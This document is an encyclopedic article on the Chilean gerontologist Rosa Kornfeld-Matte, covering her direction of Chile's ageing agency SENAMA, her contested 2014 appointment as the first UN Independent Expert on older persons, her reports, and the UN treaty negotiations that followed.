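# Rosa Kornfeld-Matte: ageing policy in Chile and the rights of older persons at the United Nations

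## Who is Rosa Kornfeld-Matte, and what did they do in Chile?

Rosa Kornfeld-Matte is a Chilean gerontologist who directed Chile's government agency for older people from 2010 to 2014, then became the first United Nations Independent Expert on the human rights of older persons. The UN post lasted two terms, from 2014 to 2020, according to Observatorio del Envejecimiento UC's *Nueva Constitución y personas mayores* (2021). Kornfeld-Matte spent about two decades at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile in Santiago before taking either job. Chilean documents usually give the name as Rosa or Rosita Kornfeld Matte, without the hyphen.

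The Chilean agency is the Servicio Nacional del Adulto Mayor, or SENAMA. Law 19.828 of September 2002 created it. It has its own legal personality and assets, and reports to the President through the Ministry of Social Development. Its job is to propose policy on ageing, coordinate the ministries whose work affects people aged 60 and over, and run some programmes itself.

The Human Rights Council is a body of 47 member states in Geneva that creates expert mandates and receives the experts' reports. An Independent Expert is an unpaid specialist whom the Council appoints to report on one subject and who cannot enforce any findings. The Open-ended Working Group on Ageing belonged to the General Assembly and met in New York, where states debated whether older persons need a new treaty. The Madrid International Plan of Action on Ageing of 2002 (the Madrid Plan) already existed, but it is a UN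 policy programme that binds no government.

### The university years

Kornfeld-Matte first trained as a French teacher, at the Catholic University in 1977, and took a degree in social gerontology at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid in 1997. Both dates come from *Rosa Kornfeld Matte*, a profile on the website of ANID, Chile's national research agency. The United Nations' *Panellists' Bio* (2016) describes the Madrid degree as a master's and adds that Kornfeld-Matte worked at the Catholic University for 22 years and founded its programme for older people.

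The dates make it plausible that Kornfeld-Matte founded the programme, but they don't prove it. In the July 2014 slide presentation *Centro de Geriatría y Gerontología UC*, Kornfeld (2014) put the programme's age at 25 years, so it began around 1989. Kornfeld-Matte had been at the university for 22 years before moving to government in 2010, and so arrived at about the same time. But ANID lists Kornfeld-Matte as the programme's director only from 1993.

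The programme offers people over 50 courses in art, philosophy, history and basic computing, and more than 34,000 students had taken part by mid-2014. Kornfeld-Matte also ran courses for professionals: a distance diploma in social gerontology from 2004, another for municipal managers in 2007, and a course in 2008–2009 for the staff of Vínculos, a state programme that gives social support to poor older people. Vínculos was one of the programmes Kornfeld-Matte would soon oversee at SENAMA.

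In *Effects of University Programs for Older Adults* (2013), Fernandez-Ballesteros, Caprara and colleagues evaluated four university programmes, in Madrid, Mexico, Havana and at the Catholic University in Santiago. Kornfeld-Matte is seventh of the twelve authors. The team compared 313 students, aged 50 to 87 and three-quarters of them women, with 190 people of similar age who did not attend, and measured both groups before and after the 2009–2010 courses. The students came to see their own ageing, and older people as a group, more favourably, and had fewer negative emotions. But they also came to think that the surrounding culture sees old age more negatively, an odd result for a programme meant to counter stereotypes, possibly because they had become more alert to prejudice.

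The evidence is limited because people were not randomly assigned to the courses, and those who sign up for university at 70 may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how they change over a year. At least one author had also directed one of the programmes being evaluated. ANID lists two further publications on what ordinary people mean by "ageing well", one of which compares ten Latin American and European countries.

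### Running SENAMA, 2010–2014

Kornfeld-Matte became national director of SENAMA in 2010, the year Sebastián Piñera took office as President. The change of government led the agency to replace the coordinators of all fifteen regional offices. The fullest record of what followed is SENAMA's annual management report, *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2011*, which names Kornfeld-Matte as director. The report is the agency's own account of its work, so its coverage figures give the number of people reached and seldom show how the programmes affected them.

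At the end of 2011, SENAMA had only 100 permanent staff and another 95 on fee contracts, for a country where about 15% of the population was 60 or older. The state contributed 11.9 billion pesos that year, roughly 25 million US dollars at the time. Its contribution barely changed in 2012 and then rose sharply. Dipres, the finance ministry's budget office, put the proposed 2013 budget 64.7% above the 2012 budget law after adjusting for inflation, but SENAMA received less than was proposed. The table combines SENAMA's figures for 2011 with those in Dipres' *Informe de Ejecución Trimestral Periodo 2012* and its counterpart for 2013.

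| SENAMA, billions of pesos of each year | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial budget | 12.0 | 12.2 | 20.8 |
| Revised budget | 13.7 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| State contribution in practice | 11.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 |

SENAMA's small grants reached the most people in 2011. Older people's clubs and associations submitted 6,643 proposals, and SENAMA funded 3,472, at an average of about 900,000 pesos each. By the agency's count, these projects benefited 162,400 people. Vínculos reached 11,085 people, and a subsidised holiday scheme reached 11,320.

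Residential care went much less smoothly. Of the fourteen new long-stay homes the government had planned for poor and dependent older people, only one opened in 2011, a 70-place home in Punta Arenas. Seven of SENAMA's eight tenders for contracts to run homes ended without an award, and five buildings were not ready for handover, so the agency could not buy their equipment. The budget for housing and care services was revised from 3.5 billion pesos to 2.4 billion during the year, and only 0.9 billion was spent. SENAMA expected twelve homes with 618 places to be running during 2012 and all fourteen by 2013. Meanwhile it paid an older charity, the Consejo Nacional de Protección a la Ancianidad, to house 722 people in thirteen homes.

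The agency started from very little on elder abuse. A law that took effect in 2010 had added the mistreatment of older people to Chile's rules on family violence and its criminal code. In 2011 SENAMA held training seminars in every region, took 2,351 cases through a free telephone line, and secured a permanent budget line for the following year. The abuse programme opened in April 2012, according to *Maltrato a las personas mayores en Chile* (Abusleme and Caballero, 2014), a book from SENAMA's research unit. The agency also commissioned a study of the Santiago region, published as *El maltrato hacia las personas mayores en la Región Metropolitana, Chile* (edited by Abusleme and Guajardo, 2013), and another of Valparaíso. Kornfeld-Matte acknowledged in the foreword to the 2014 book that two regional studies could not give a national picture.

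### Who made the Positive Ageing Policy?

The largest project of these years was the Política Integral de Envejecimiento Positivo, the Positive Ageing Policy for 2012–2025. Part of the groundwork was a consultation in 2011 with 1,500 leaders of older people's organisations, from which Kornfeld later drew a list of fourteen requests. The leaders wanted home care, more specialists in geriatrics and equal access to health services. They also asked for part-time jobs without age discrimination, lower taxes, better transport, and action to prevent and report abuse. (SENAMA's annual report counts 1,414 participants at fifteen regional meetings of leaders that year, which may be the same exercise.)

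The policy has three general aims: to protect older people's functional health (their ability to manage daily life), improve their integration and participation in society, and raise their subjective well-being. Thirteen specific aims fall under these, ranging from health care and housing to access to justice and research. Barrales (2025), in *Pertinencia de la oferta de programas sociales en Chile*, describes the policy's purpose as joining up programmes that various public bodies had been running separately.

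The 2016 UN biography credits Kornfeld-Matte with having "designed and implemented" this policy, but Chilean documents from the time describe a more collective process. SENAMA says that it and the Ministry of Social Development set up a technical committee to draft the policy, with members from fifteen other public bodies, including the health, education, labour, housing and justice ministries and the budget office. Municipal officials also contributed, through regional plans funded by Spanish development aid. The committee's proposal then went to the President for approval.

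Piñera presented the policy at a Santiago care home on 31 May 2012 and called it the work of many people over a long time. The published speech, Piñera (2012), in *Adulto Mayor*, does not mention Kornfeld-Matte, but presidents rarely thank agency heads by name, so the omission means little. Piñera also claimed that a comprehensive policy for older people "simply did not exist" in Chile before, but Barrales records that the country had adopted a national policy for older adults in 1996 and updated it in 2005. The 2012 policy was therefore not the first, though it may well have been broader.

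"Designed" is accurate if it means that Kornfeld-Matte headed one of the two institutions that led the drafting. These documents don't show which parts were the director's own ideas. "Implemented" is harder to defend, because the policy was to run until 2025 and Kornfeld-Matte led SENAMA for less than two years of it. The magazine Enlace en Red reported in *Es necesario que avancemos en el reconocimiento de las personas mayores* that a successor, the sociologist Rayen Inglés, took over on 1 April 2014.

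During that time, SENAMA launched three care programmes: help at home, day centres, and a fund for non-profit long-stay homes. Home care had been among the fourteen requests. The programmes continued after the change of government, at least at first. A little over a year into the job, Inglés described home care and long-stay homes as part of the agency's work, along with fifteen new day centres and residences that President Michelle Bachelet had promised.

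Later assessments of the policy are mixed. Barrales used the policy's thirteen aims as a framework to compare sixteen national programmes in force in 2024 with the needs found in surveys of older Chileans. On paper, the programmes matched those needs well and did not merely duplicate one another, but several addressed a problem only superficially or stopped too soon to solve it. Barrales compared how the programmes were meant to work, so the comparison cannot show whether older people ended up better off.

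Criticism of the policy has been harsher on coordination, its main promise. Universidad Diego Portales' *Envejecimiento y DDHH* (2020), a chapter in the university's human rights report, found that SENAMA was short of staff and money, too centralised, and without enough authority to coordinate programmes for older people. An agency in that position can convene ministries but has few means of making them act. In 2025, the policy's last year, Centro de Políticas Públicas UC's *Propuestas presidenciales en longevidad y envejecimiento* (2025) told presidential candidates that the absence of structural policies had deepened inequity and neglect. Most of this happened after Kornfeld-Matte had left, so it would be unfair to blame her for all of it, but it is evidence that the policy was not fully put into practice.

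### Pensions are not enough

After SENAMA, Kornfeld-Matte returned to the Catholic University as executive director of its Centre for Geriatrics and Gerontology. The July 2014 presentation, from the first months in that job, is the clearest statement of the views Kornfeld-Matte formed at SENAMA.

The presentation started from the principle that a pension is a right. Drawing on UN standards, Kornfeld listed compulsory old-age insurance, a flexible retirement age, and a non-contributory benefit for those without a pension. But the right to an adequate standard of living also covers health care, housing, transport, education and participation in social life, so pension reform alone cannot secure it. The presentation proposed a single system of social protection built on secure income, functional health, continuing education and social participation. Two of these four elements repeat aims of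 the 2012 policy almost word for word. Income had been one of that policy's thirteen specific aims, and the presentation listed it first.

The figures in the slides explain why. Only 28% of people over 60 had paid work, and pensions were low. A new price index for older people showed their costs rising by 5.3%, and by 5.6% for those who were vulnerable, against 4.7% for the population as a whole. Health services also fell short, as 7.4% of older people used geriatric services while 63.4% said they would like to. People over 60 had an average of seven years of schooling, and 13% went online without help.

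The 2011 SENAMA report is mostly about programmes, places and beneficiaries, while the 2014 slides start from what older people can claim as a right. The international debate that Kornfeld-Matte had joined while still in government also used the language of rights.

### The request to the United Nations

SENAMA had an international agenda from early on. In November 2011 it hosted a meeting in Santiago with the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, where representatives of more than twenty countries prepared for the Madrid Plan's tenth anniversary. SENAMA linked the event to the goal of a convention on the rights of older persons, which Latin American governments had set out in their Brasília Declaration of 2007.

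Kornfeld-Matte had already presented that goal in New York, in a speech at the second session of the Open-ended Working Group on Ageing. The text of the speech is undated, but the session took place in 2011. Chile's delegation included officials and people from universities, civil society and an advisory committee of older people.

In a speech barely a page long, Kornfeld-Matte told the other delegations on behalf of the Chilean government that the diagnosis had advanced a great deal since the 1990s, both in Chile and abroad, and that countries should now commit themselves to defending older people's rights. She asked for a group to draft a future convention on the rights of older persons, though states were still arguing over whether they needed one. She also asked for a UN special rapporteur on ageing. The Human Rights Council later created a very similar post, called Independent Expert,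 and appointed Kornfeld-Matte to it in 2014.

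## How did Kornfeld-Matte become the first UN Independent Expert on older persons, and how did they use the post?

The UN Human Rights Council created the post on 27 September 2013, about two years after Kornfeld-Matte asked for a similar one in New York. It did so by adopting resolution 24/20, *The human rights of older persons* (2013), without a vote. More than fifty states sponsored the resolution, including Chile and every other country in Latin America and the Caribbean. In *UN Human Rights Council creates new independent expert on older people's rights*, Sleap called this a "landmark decision" on behalf of HelpAge, an international network that campaigns for older people.

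The wording of the mandate helps to explain why states that were still arguing over a treaty could agree on an expert. The Council wanted the expert to assess how well states apply existing international law to older people, and to look for good practice and "gaps in the implementation of existing law". An expert who finds that states neglect this law can recommend that they apply it better. The case for a treaty depends on gaps in the law itself, and the Council left that question to the Open-ended Working Group on Ageing.

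The expert was also to assess what the Madrid Plan had meant for human rights, make older people aware of their rights, and work with governments on practical measures. The Council asked the expert to focus particularly on older women, people with disabilities, people of African descent, indigenous people, refugees and people living on the streets, among others. The term was three years, with a first report due in September 2014 and a comprehensive one in September 2016. The Secretary-General was to bring the comprehensive report to the Working Group's attention.

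### How the Council chooses its experts

A Consultative Group of five state representatives, usually ambassadors, with one from each of the UN's regional groups, vets the applicants for each post. It sends the Council's President a ranked shortlist. After further consultations, the President proposes one person for each post, and the Council approves the appointments. The Universal Rights Group's *Special Procedures mandate-holders*, an analysis by a Geneva think tank, lists the main criteria as expertise, experience, independence, impartiality, personal integrity and objectivity. The Council must also consider gender balance, geography and the representation of different legal systems.

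The President can depart from the Consultative Group's ranking, as The Jerusalem Post noted in *UNHRC delays appointing new special rapporteur to replace Falk* in March 2014, though Peru's delegation maintained that the President must justify doing so. That makes the President an obvious target for lobbying, and the known letters of protest in 2014 went to the President. The United Nations has since published working methods, dating from 2020, that require members of the Consultative Group to tell one another if a state or anyone else approaches them about a candidate.

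There was also an unusual number of posts to fill that year. The Council had renewed many mandates and appointed new experts in 2007 and 2008, and most of them had now served the customary two terms of three years. By the Universal Rights Group's count, 26 posts needed new holders during 2014, and 17 of those appointments were due in March. (The UN's figure for March is 19, because it includes two members of a body on indigenous peoples' rights that the think tank does not count.)

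### Israel Doron and the Arab Group

The first choice for the older persons post was Israel Doron, an Israeli professor of gerontology at the University of Haifa. Exeter College, Oxford's *Israel Doron* describes him as a specialist in law and ageing who has three law degrees and founded an association offering "Law in the Service of the Elderly". On paper, his background closely matched a mandate about how states apply the law to older people.

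On 13 March 2014 Ali Mohamed Majawr, Yemen's ambassador in Geneva and coordinator of the Arab Group, wrote to the Council's President, Baudelaire Ndong Ella of Gabon. Majawr expressed disappointment at the choice of an expert from a country without diplomatic relations with many Arab, Islamic and other states, and wrote that these states would find it difficult to deal with the expert or to facilitate visits. Majawr asked Ndong Ella to reconsider but suggested no other candidate. Human Rights Voices, an advocacy group strongly critical of the UN's treatment of Israel, has the text on its website as *Letter from the Arab Group*.

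Majawr's objection had a practical side, since an expert can make an official visit only if the host government agrees. But an Independent Expert does not represent a government, and diplomatic relations are not among the Council's criteria. Majawr objected to Doron's nationality and did not question Doron's expertise or impartiality.

Ndong Ella did not give in immediately. Two weeks later the President circulated a list of 19 names to member states, and The Jerusalem Post reported that Doron was still on it.

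The Council was due to approve the list on 28 March, the last day of its session. UN Geneva's official summary, *Human Rights Council Adopts 14 Texts and Closes Twenty-Fifth Regular Session* (2014), records that Peru asked for a postponement. It complained that it could not tell where the President had departed from the Consultative Group's order of priority, and also raised geographical representation and gender balance. According to The Jerusalem Post, Peru considered Latin America under-represented and objected that most of the candidates were men. Ndong Ella replied that geography had also concerned the presidency, and the Council postponed all 19 appointments.

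There was a separate dispute over the expert on the Palestinian territories. Human Rights Voices' *Appointment of Special Procedure Mandate Holders* attributes the delay partly to a wish to avoid a vote that the United States had threatened over that post. The official summary mentions no such threat, but it covers only what delegates said in the room.

The Council extended the terms of the outgoing experts to cover the delay, according to *TRANSPARENCY*, a notice from the children's rights network CRIN. The older persons mandate was new and had no outgoing expert, so it stayed vacant.

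### The list of 8 May

Ndong Ella presented a new list on 8 May 2014 that replaced Doron with Kornfeld-Matte. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Appoints 19 Human Rights Experts* (2014) announced the appointments without mentioning the change. Lazaroff, in *UNHRC president replaces Falk with pro-Palestinian Indonesian diplomat*, reported that the President had dropped Doron in favour of Kornfeld-Matte and that none of the 19 was Israeli.

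The change may have been a response to the Arab Group, which had asked for a different candidate. It may also have been a response to Peru's complaints, since replacing an Israeli man with a Chilean woman went some way towards meeting them. Nine of the 19 people on the May list were women, and four came from Latin America. The Universal Rights Group found signs of a deliberate effort on gender across the appointments from January to May, in which women made up 39% of eligible applicants but 56% of those selected. The regional complaint remained, however, and Peru and Argentina were still objecting to the list on the day.

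The President's handling of the Palestinian territories post makes the Arab Group's influence more plausible. Ndong Ella passed over the Consultative Group's three candidates for that post and chose the Indonesian diplomat Makarim Wibisono. When a Kuwaiti delegate asked why, Ndong Ella answered that members of the Arab Group had requested an alternative. The objection to Doron probably mattered too, but neither the official notice nor Lazaroff's report contains a comparable explanation of her removal, so how much it mattered relative to gender and region remains a guess.

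It is also unclear whether, and where, the Consultative Group ranked Kornfeld-Matte. According to the UN's notice, all 19 appointments were based on proposals from the group's members. But the 19 included Wibisono, whom the group had not shortlisted, according to Lazaroff, so the notice doesn't show that the group ranked Kornfeld-Matte. Nothing in the official records or the news coverage suggests that Kornfeld-Matte had any part in the dispute.

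Kornfeld-Matte brought the experience of running SENAMA but, unlike Doron, was not a lawyer. Universal Rights Group noted "broad satisfaction in Geneva" with the appointees as a whole, but conceded that such judgements are subjective. HelpAge was pleased simply to have the post filled and, in Sleap's *UN Human Rights Council appoints Independent Expert on older people's rights*, welcomed it as the first international UN mechanism devoted to older people's human rights.

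### Six years in the post

Kornfeld-Matte took office on 1 June 2014 (UN Human Rights Council, 2016) and had to report to the Council almost immediately. The first report therefore covered less than two months of activity, from 2 June to 28 July, and offered only "preliminary considerations" on the mandate.

The dispute over the appointment does not seem to have carried over into the first meeting with the Council that September. The State of Israel (2014) welcomed Kornfeld-Matte, promised "constructive and fruitful cooperation" and described its plans for dementia care. The Arab Group spoke in the same debate, which also dealt with modern slavery, according to UN Geneva (2014). Israel's delegation singled out the report's division of older people's social rights into three groups, the second of which was the right to improve functional health. Protecting functional health had been the first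 aim of Chile's 2012 ageing policy, so Kornfeld-Matte had brought at least some of SENAMA's vocabulary to Geneva.

Besides writing thematic reports, an Independent Expert can visit a country, meet officials and older people, and publish findings and recommendations. The expert can write to a government about an alleged violation, whether it concerns one person or a law or practice. Experts also hold consultations and make public statements.

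Kornfeld-Matte used public statements from the start. On 1 October 2014, the International Day of Older Persons, the expert called on all states to include older people's concerns throughout the post-2015 development goals. The statement, reposted by Humania as *We cannot afford to leave behind hundreds of millions of older persons* (2014), also urged governments to combat ageism and age discrimination. A year later, Kornfeld-Matte returned to the Council for another debate, summarised in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue on the Rights of Older Persons* (2015).

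The country visits included Slovenia in 2014, Austria and Mauritius in 2015, Singapore in 2016, Namibia in 2017, Georgia and Montenegro in 2018, and China in 2019. Conditions for older people vary widely among these countries, but the countries are not a representative sample, because a government that mistreats its older citizens has little reason to invite a UN expert. In *As the world ages, more must be done*, written after about eighteen months in the job, Kornfeld-Matte presented the work largely as a search for practices that other regions could copy, and stressed that this was impossible without cooperation.

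The comprehensive report went to the UN Human Rights Council in September 2016, and the Council renewed the mandate that month. In resolution 33/5, also titled *The human rights of older persons*, it welcomed the Independent Expert's work and took note of the reports "with appreciation". The Council renewed the mandate again in 2019, but Kornfeld-Matte could not serve another full term because an expert may serve no more than six years.

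Kornfeld-Matte visited New Zealand from 2 to 12 March 2020, in the last months of the job. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, the day before the visit ended. By then the disease was spreading through care homes in Europe.

On 27 March Kornfeld-Matte issued a statement on the danger to older people, calling reports of residents abandoned in care homes, and of bodies found there, alarming and unacceptable. Kornfeld-Matte feared that hospitals short of ventilators would ration them by age alone, and argued that doctors should decide on medical need and scientific evidence instead. Kornfeld-Matte supported physical distancing but warned that it must not become social exclusion, and asked for safe ways to keep isolated people in contact with others.

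Claudia Mahler succeeded Kornfeld-Matte in May 2020. Mahler still held the post in September 2025, when GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Independent Expert* (2025) recorded the presentation of a report on older people's rights to work and to social protection. A draft resolution before the UN Human Rights Council (2025) that month recognised the mandate's importance in raising awareness of older people's rights.

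## What did the reports say about older people's rights and the need for a treaty?

Kornfeld-Matte reported to the Human Rights Council every year from 2014 to 2019 as its Independent Expert. Speaking for Chile in 2011, she had directly asked for a group to draft a convention. The Council had told its Independent Expert to study how states applied existing law, and her reports were more cautious about a treaty.

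### Scattered law and the right to decide

The first report is Kornfeld-Matte's *Report of the Independent Expert on the enjoyment of all human rights* (UN document A/HRC/27/46), published in July 2014, not 2015 as Wikipedia states. In it, she examined what protection older people already had in international law, drawing on treaties, earlier UN studies and talks with experts and campaigners.

Kornfeld-Matte found that older people had a good deal of protection, but that it was scattered. In the report, Kornfeld-Matte called this "regulatory dispersion" and expressly distinguished it from a "legal gap". Only a few treaties mention age. The convention on migrant workers bans discrimination based on age, the convention on discrimination against women mentions old age in connection with social security, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the Disability Convention)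 refers to age several times. Otherwise, obligations towards older people are implicit.

Kornfeld-Matte listed five consequences of having no single treaty. Existing rules do not add up to principles that could guide governments, and general standards leave out rights specific to older people. It is hard to say what states owe older people. The bodies that monitor treaties generally ignore this group, and ageing is not visible enough for the public to learn about it. The 2018 report has the same list almost word for word.

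Kornfeld-Matte made no formal recommendations in 2014, but she outlined a list of rights. Some were modest, such as flexible hours for older workers. Others went far beyond existing law. For example, she derived a ban on imprisoning older people from the rights to life and to a dignified death, without citing a treaty or specifying the age at which the ban would apply.

A year later, in a second *Report of the Independent Expert on the enjoyment of all human rights* (A/HRC/30/43), Kornfeld-Matte (2015) asked how older people can stay in charge of their lives once they need care. This report also relied mainly on legal texts and earlier UN work. She defined autonomy as control over the decisions that affect one's life, with help if necessary. Independence means living without assistance, or at least without so much that other people make the decisions. A person who can no longer live alone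 may therefore still have autonomy.

Much then depends on legal capacity, the law's recognition that a person can hold and exercise rights, which guardianship can remove. Following the Disability Convention, Kornfeld-Matte argued that states should replace guardians who decide for a person with supporters who help the person decide. Under this approach, if serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, decisions should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences rather than a judgement about their best interests. But the recommendations also include "best interests" alongside will and preferences. The two standards can conflict, for instance when someone with dementia wants to stay in a home that relatives consider unsafe.

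Kornfeld-Matte argued that help from families cannot replace the state's obligations, and that forcing people into institutions violates their rights. Abuse by carers was still a taboo subject in many countries. Poor training, high staff turnover and tolerance of aggression towards patients raised the risk of abuse. She asked states to make elder abuse a crime, set up residents' councils and ombudsman-like posts inside care homes, support family carers, and make palliative care a legal right. In her recommendations, she urged states to ratify existing treaties but did not ask for a new UN convention.

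### The comprehensive report of 2016

The *Report of the Independent Expert on the enjoyment of all human rights* (Kornfeld-Matte, 2016, A/HRC/33/44) used two questionnaires, one on existing law and one on the Madrid Plan. The first, sent in November 2015, received 74 replies by June 2016, from 40 states, 14 national human rights institutions, 19 non-governmental organisations and one intergovernmental body. The second received 103 replies, 44 of them from states. The UN has 193 member states, so fewer than a quarter answered each one.

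Governments were also describing their own good practice, and Kornfeld-Matte acknowledged that nobody could fully assess it without visiting. The report does not name the countries in its examples, but the UN put nearly all the replies online.

Many countries had laws against discrimination, but some laws on age covered only employment. Older people could still find loans, mortgages and insurance unavailable or too expensive because companies used age to judge risk. Kornfeld-Matte wanted an explicit ban on direct and indirect age discrimination, with public bodies to monitor it and a way for people to complain. At work, she wanted the ban to cover recruitment, promotion, pay and dismissal. States had tried subsidies for employers, career advice, and registers that match older people's skills with what employers need.

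Kornfeld-Matte saw signs that abuse of older people was frequent in every type of setting, often by partners, children or other relatives, but reliable data were scarce. Respondents wrote about prevention and training but had little to report on help for victims. They also gave little information on support for family carers, and Kornfeld-Matte thought human rights treaties did not cover this support well enough. In dementia care, people often used locked doors, forced bathing and psychotropic drugs as restraints, even where the law might not allow it.

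Kornfeld-Matte preferred pensions that do not depend on past contributions, because contributory schemes tend to leave women with less. A universal pension for everyone above a certain age also avoids the need for a means test or employment record. She acknowledged that paying for social security was a growing concern, but did not estimate what such a pension would cost.

The questionnaire responses contained little or nothing on legal capacity, long-term and palliative care, legal remedies or housing. AGE Platform Europe's *UN Expert calls for further international instruments*, a response from a campaigning network, drew attention to these omissions. A missing answer doesn't prove that a country offers no protection, but the gaps leave the 2016 report with the least information on some of the subjects that had mattered most in 2015.

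Kornfeld-Matte could not establish how far the Madrid Plan had shaped national plans on ageing, although most of the states that replied had such plans and most of the plans came after 2002. She was more willing to credit it with making discrimination and abuse visible. Her conclusion that the Madrid Plan was "not sufficient" rests mostly on the kind of document it is, not on the states' replies. It refers to human rights but treats ageing mainly as a development matter, and its drafters did not design it to close gaps in legal protection.

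Campaigners drew a stronger conclusion from the report than Kornfeld-Matte did. In *UN member states can no longer prevent a convention*, an article for HelpAge, Small called the finding on the Madrid Plan unequivocal and argued that states could no longer delay. Kornfeld-Matte had asked states to work out the best way to strengthen protection and to consider the proposals already made, "notably" a convention. The other proposals included an optional protocol, which adds to an existing treaty. Human Rights Watch (2016) also suggested a smaller step, a debate on autonomy in recognition of the 2015 report.

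### Exclusion and emergencies

The *Report of the Independent Expert on the enjoyment of all human rights* (Kornfeld-Matte, 2018, A/HRC/39/50) examined social exclusion, meaning the loss of resources, services and relationships that most other people have. It combined academic research with a close reading of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and its New Urban Agenda, a non-binding programme for cities.

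Much of the report concerns gentrification. Rising housing costs can push poorer older people to the outskirts, while those who stay may lose their clubs, day centres and familiar neighbours. People with dementia can become disoriented when landmarks disappear. Kornfeld-Matte gave no estimate of how many older people gentrification affects, and accepted that safety and services sometimes improve. Her main recommendations were more varied housing, non-contributory pensions, better data, and involving older people in designing policy rather than only consulting them.

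Kornfeld-Matte criticised a target in the development goals to reduce "premature" deaths from non-communicable diseases, defined as deaths before the age of 70. More than half of deaths from these diseases come later, and she warned that the target could leave people over 70 without prevention or treatment.

The last annual report, Kornfeld-Matte's *Enjoyment of all human rights by older persons* (2019), A/HRC/42/43, is about emergencies. It covers risks including the loss of land and property, income, health care and shelter. Kornfeld-Matte advised states on building frameworks to protect older people's rights in emergencies, and presented the findings to a working group of the UN Economic Commission for Europe in November 2019. According to Mahler (2020), in *Impact of the coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, that briefing informed the commission's policy brief on the subject.

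(A 2020 report on missing data about older people, UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights of older persons*, falls across the change of expert. Mahler attributed it to Kornfeld-Matte, but its summary refers to the activities of the Independent Expert "and her predecessor", which suggests that Mahler submitted it.)

### Why better implementation might not be enough

The case for a treaty begins with the fact that general human rights law rarely mentions age. Older people have all the rights in the general treaties, but governments and UN committees must work out for themselves what those rights require in old age.

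Kornfeld-Matte pointed out in 2018 that international human rights law has no agreed definition of age discrimination. Some countries consider compulsory retirement ages acceptable, while she thought they infringed the right to work. A government with a compulsory retirement age can therefore maintain that it already applies the law in full. Asking it to implement the law better doesn't resolve the disagreement, which is about what the law requires.

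Monitoring does little to help. In the Council's Universal Periodic Review, states examine one another's human rights records and make recommendations. At a 2017 meeting that Kornfeld-Matte co-hosted, experts noted that only 0.3% of the recommendations focused on older people's rights. The Madrid Plan can't make up for this because it is a non-binding development programme.

Kornfeld-Matte's usual model for a treaty on older people's rights was the Disability Convention. That convention can protect older people who have disabilities, but it would not cover many others, and she did not want to equate old age with disability. It had also prompted much guidance on including disabled people in development policy. She argued that older people got less attention in the development goals because they had no treaty of their own.

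That last claim is the weakest part of the case. The 2018 report states in one passage that the neglect is "certainly" a reflection of the missing treaty, but its conclusions state only that the missing treaty "may" explain it. In 2016 Kornfeld-Matte had counted 15 of the 17 goals as including older people, directly or by implication. References to ageing and related subjects in the New Urban Agenda also rose from three in the first draft to 27 in the final text, without any treaty.

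### The argument that existing law is sufficient

Opponents of a treaty can argue that human rights already belong to people of every age, so states need only apply the law they have. Some of Kornfeld-Matte's evidence supports this argument. UN committees had already explained how the treaties on economic and social rights and on women's rights apply to older people. The 2014 report rejected the term "legal gap". If carers restrain people with dementia where the law already forbids it, another law alone will not stop them.

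The states that held this view are harder to identify exactly. In December 2012 the General Assembly asked the Working Group to propose the main elements of a legal instrument. The vote was 54 in favour and five against (Canada, Israel, Seychelles, South Sudan and the United States), with 118 abstentions. Kornfeld-Matte gave these figures in 2016 but not the five states' reasons, and a state could have objected to the cost or timing instead. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Australian Statement* (2019) came close to this view when it welcomed discussion of how to improve "our existing international human rights architecture", but this is not an outright rejection of a treaty.

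Kornfeld-Matte argued in her reports that states cannot reliably implement obligations that nobody has made clear. The UN's Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights made a similar argument when drafting of the treaty began in July 2026, telling delegates that older people already have rights but that their protection often remains implicit, uneven or difficult to claim (United Nations, *1st Meeting, 1st session of the Intergovernmental Working Group on Older Persons*, automatic transcript). This argument is persuasive on age discrimination and legal capacity, where states disagree about what the law demands. It is less persuasive on abuse, where the main obstacles Kornfeld-Matte identified were secrecy and missing data.

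### From debate to drafting

The first treaties on older people's rights were regional. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Rights of Older Persons* reports that a convention for the Americas came into force in January 2017 and an African protocol in November 2024. At the United Nations, the Open-ended Working Group on Ageing took fourteen sessions to reach a conclusion. In decision 14/1, adopted in 2024, it acknowledged gaps in protection and recommended that states consider several responses, including a legally binding instrument. General Assembly resolution 78/324 ended the group's work that August.

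On 3 April 2025 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 58/13, *Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group for the Elaboration of a Legally Binding Instrument* (2025), without a vote. The resolution created a group of states to write a treaty and submit the draft to the Council. The group is to meet for two five-day sessions a year. Argentina, Brazil, the Gambia, the Philippines and Slovenia led the initiative, and Chile was among the sponsors of the draft resolution.

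Human Rights Watch (2025) expected the group to meet before the end of that year, but the group held its organisational meeting on 18–20 February 2026, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Work commences on new United Nations convention* (2026). Argentina chaired the first full session in Geneva from 13 to 17 July, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *UN opens talks on first treaty to protect older people's rights*.

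Delegates opened that session by discussing the treaty's structure and guiding principles. Chile offered the fifteen rights in a new national law as an example. South Africa wanted the treaty to recognise supported decision-making and respect for a person's will and preferences. Kornfeld-Matte had not been consistent on that point. The 2015 wording was mixed, and a 2018 statement on financial abuse made "best interests" the overriding consideration. Israel, which had voted against the 2012 request, welcomed the negotiations.

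*A major step forward for the rights of older persons* (2026), from the Canadian association Federal Retirees, gave 26–30 October as the dates for the second session. On 4 December the British minister Chris Elmore told an MP in a written answer that the United Kingdom was "open in principle" to a treaty (UK Parliament, *Human Rights*, 2026). This does not commit the United Kingdom to supporting whatever text emerges, and states will still have to agree on a treaty and ratify it before it binds them.

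### Do official texts credit the reports?

Some UN documents mention the reports, but mostly in general terms. In 2016 the Council used the phrase "with appreciation" about Kornfeld-Matte's reports, and a draft Council resolution of September 2025 uses it about the reports of the Independent Expert and the old Working Group. The phrase is standard diplomatic wording, and by 2025 the Independent Expert was Mahler.

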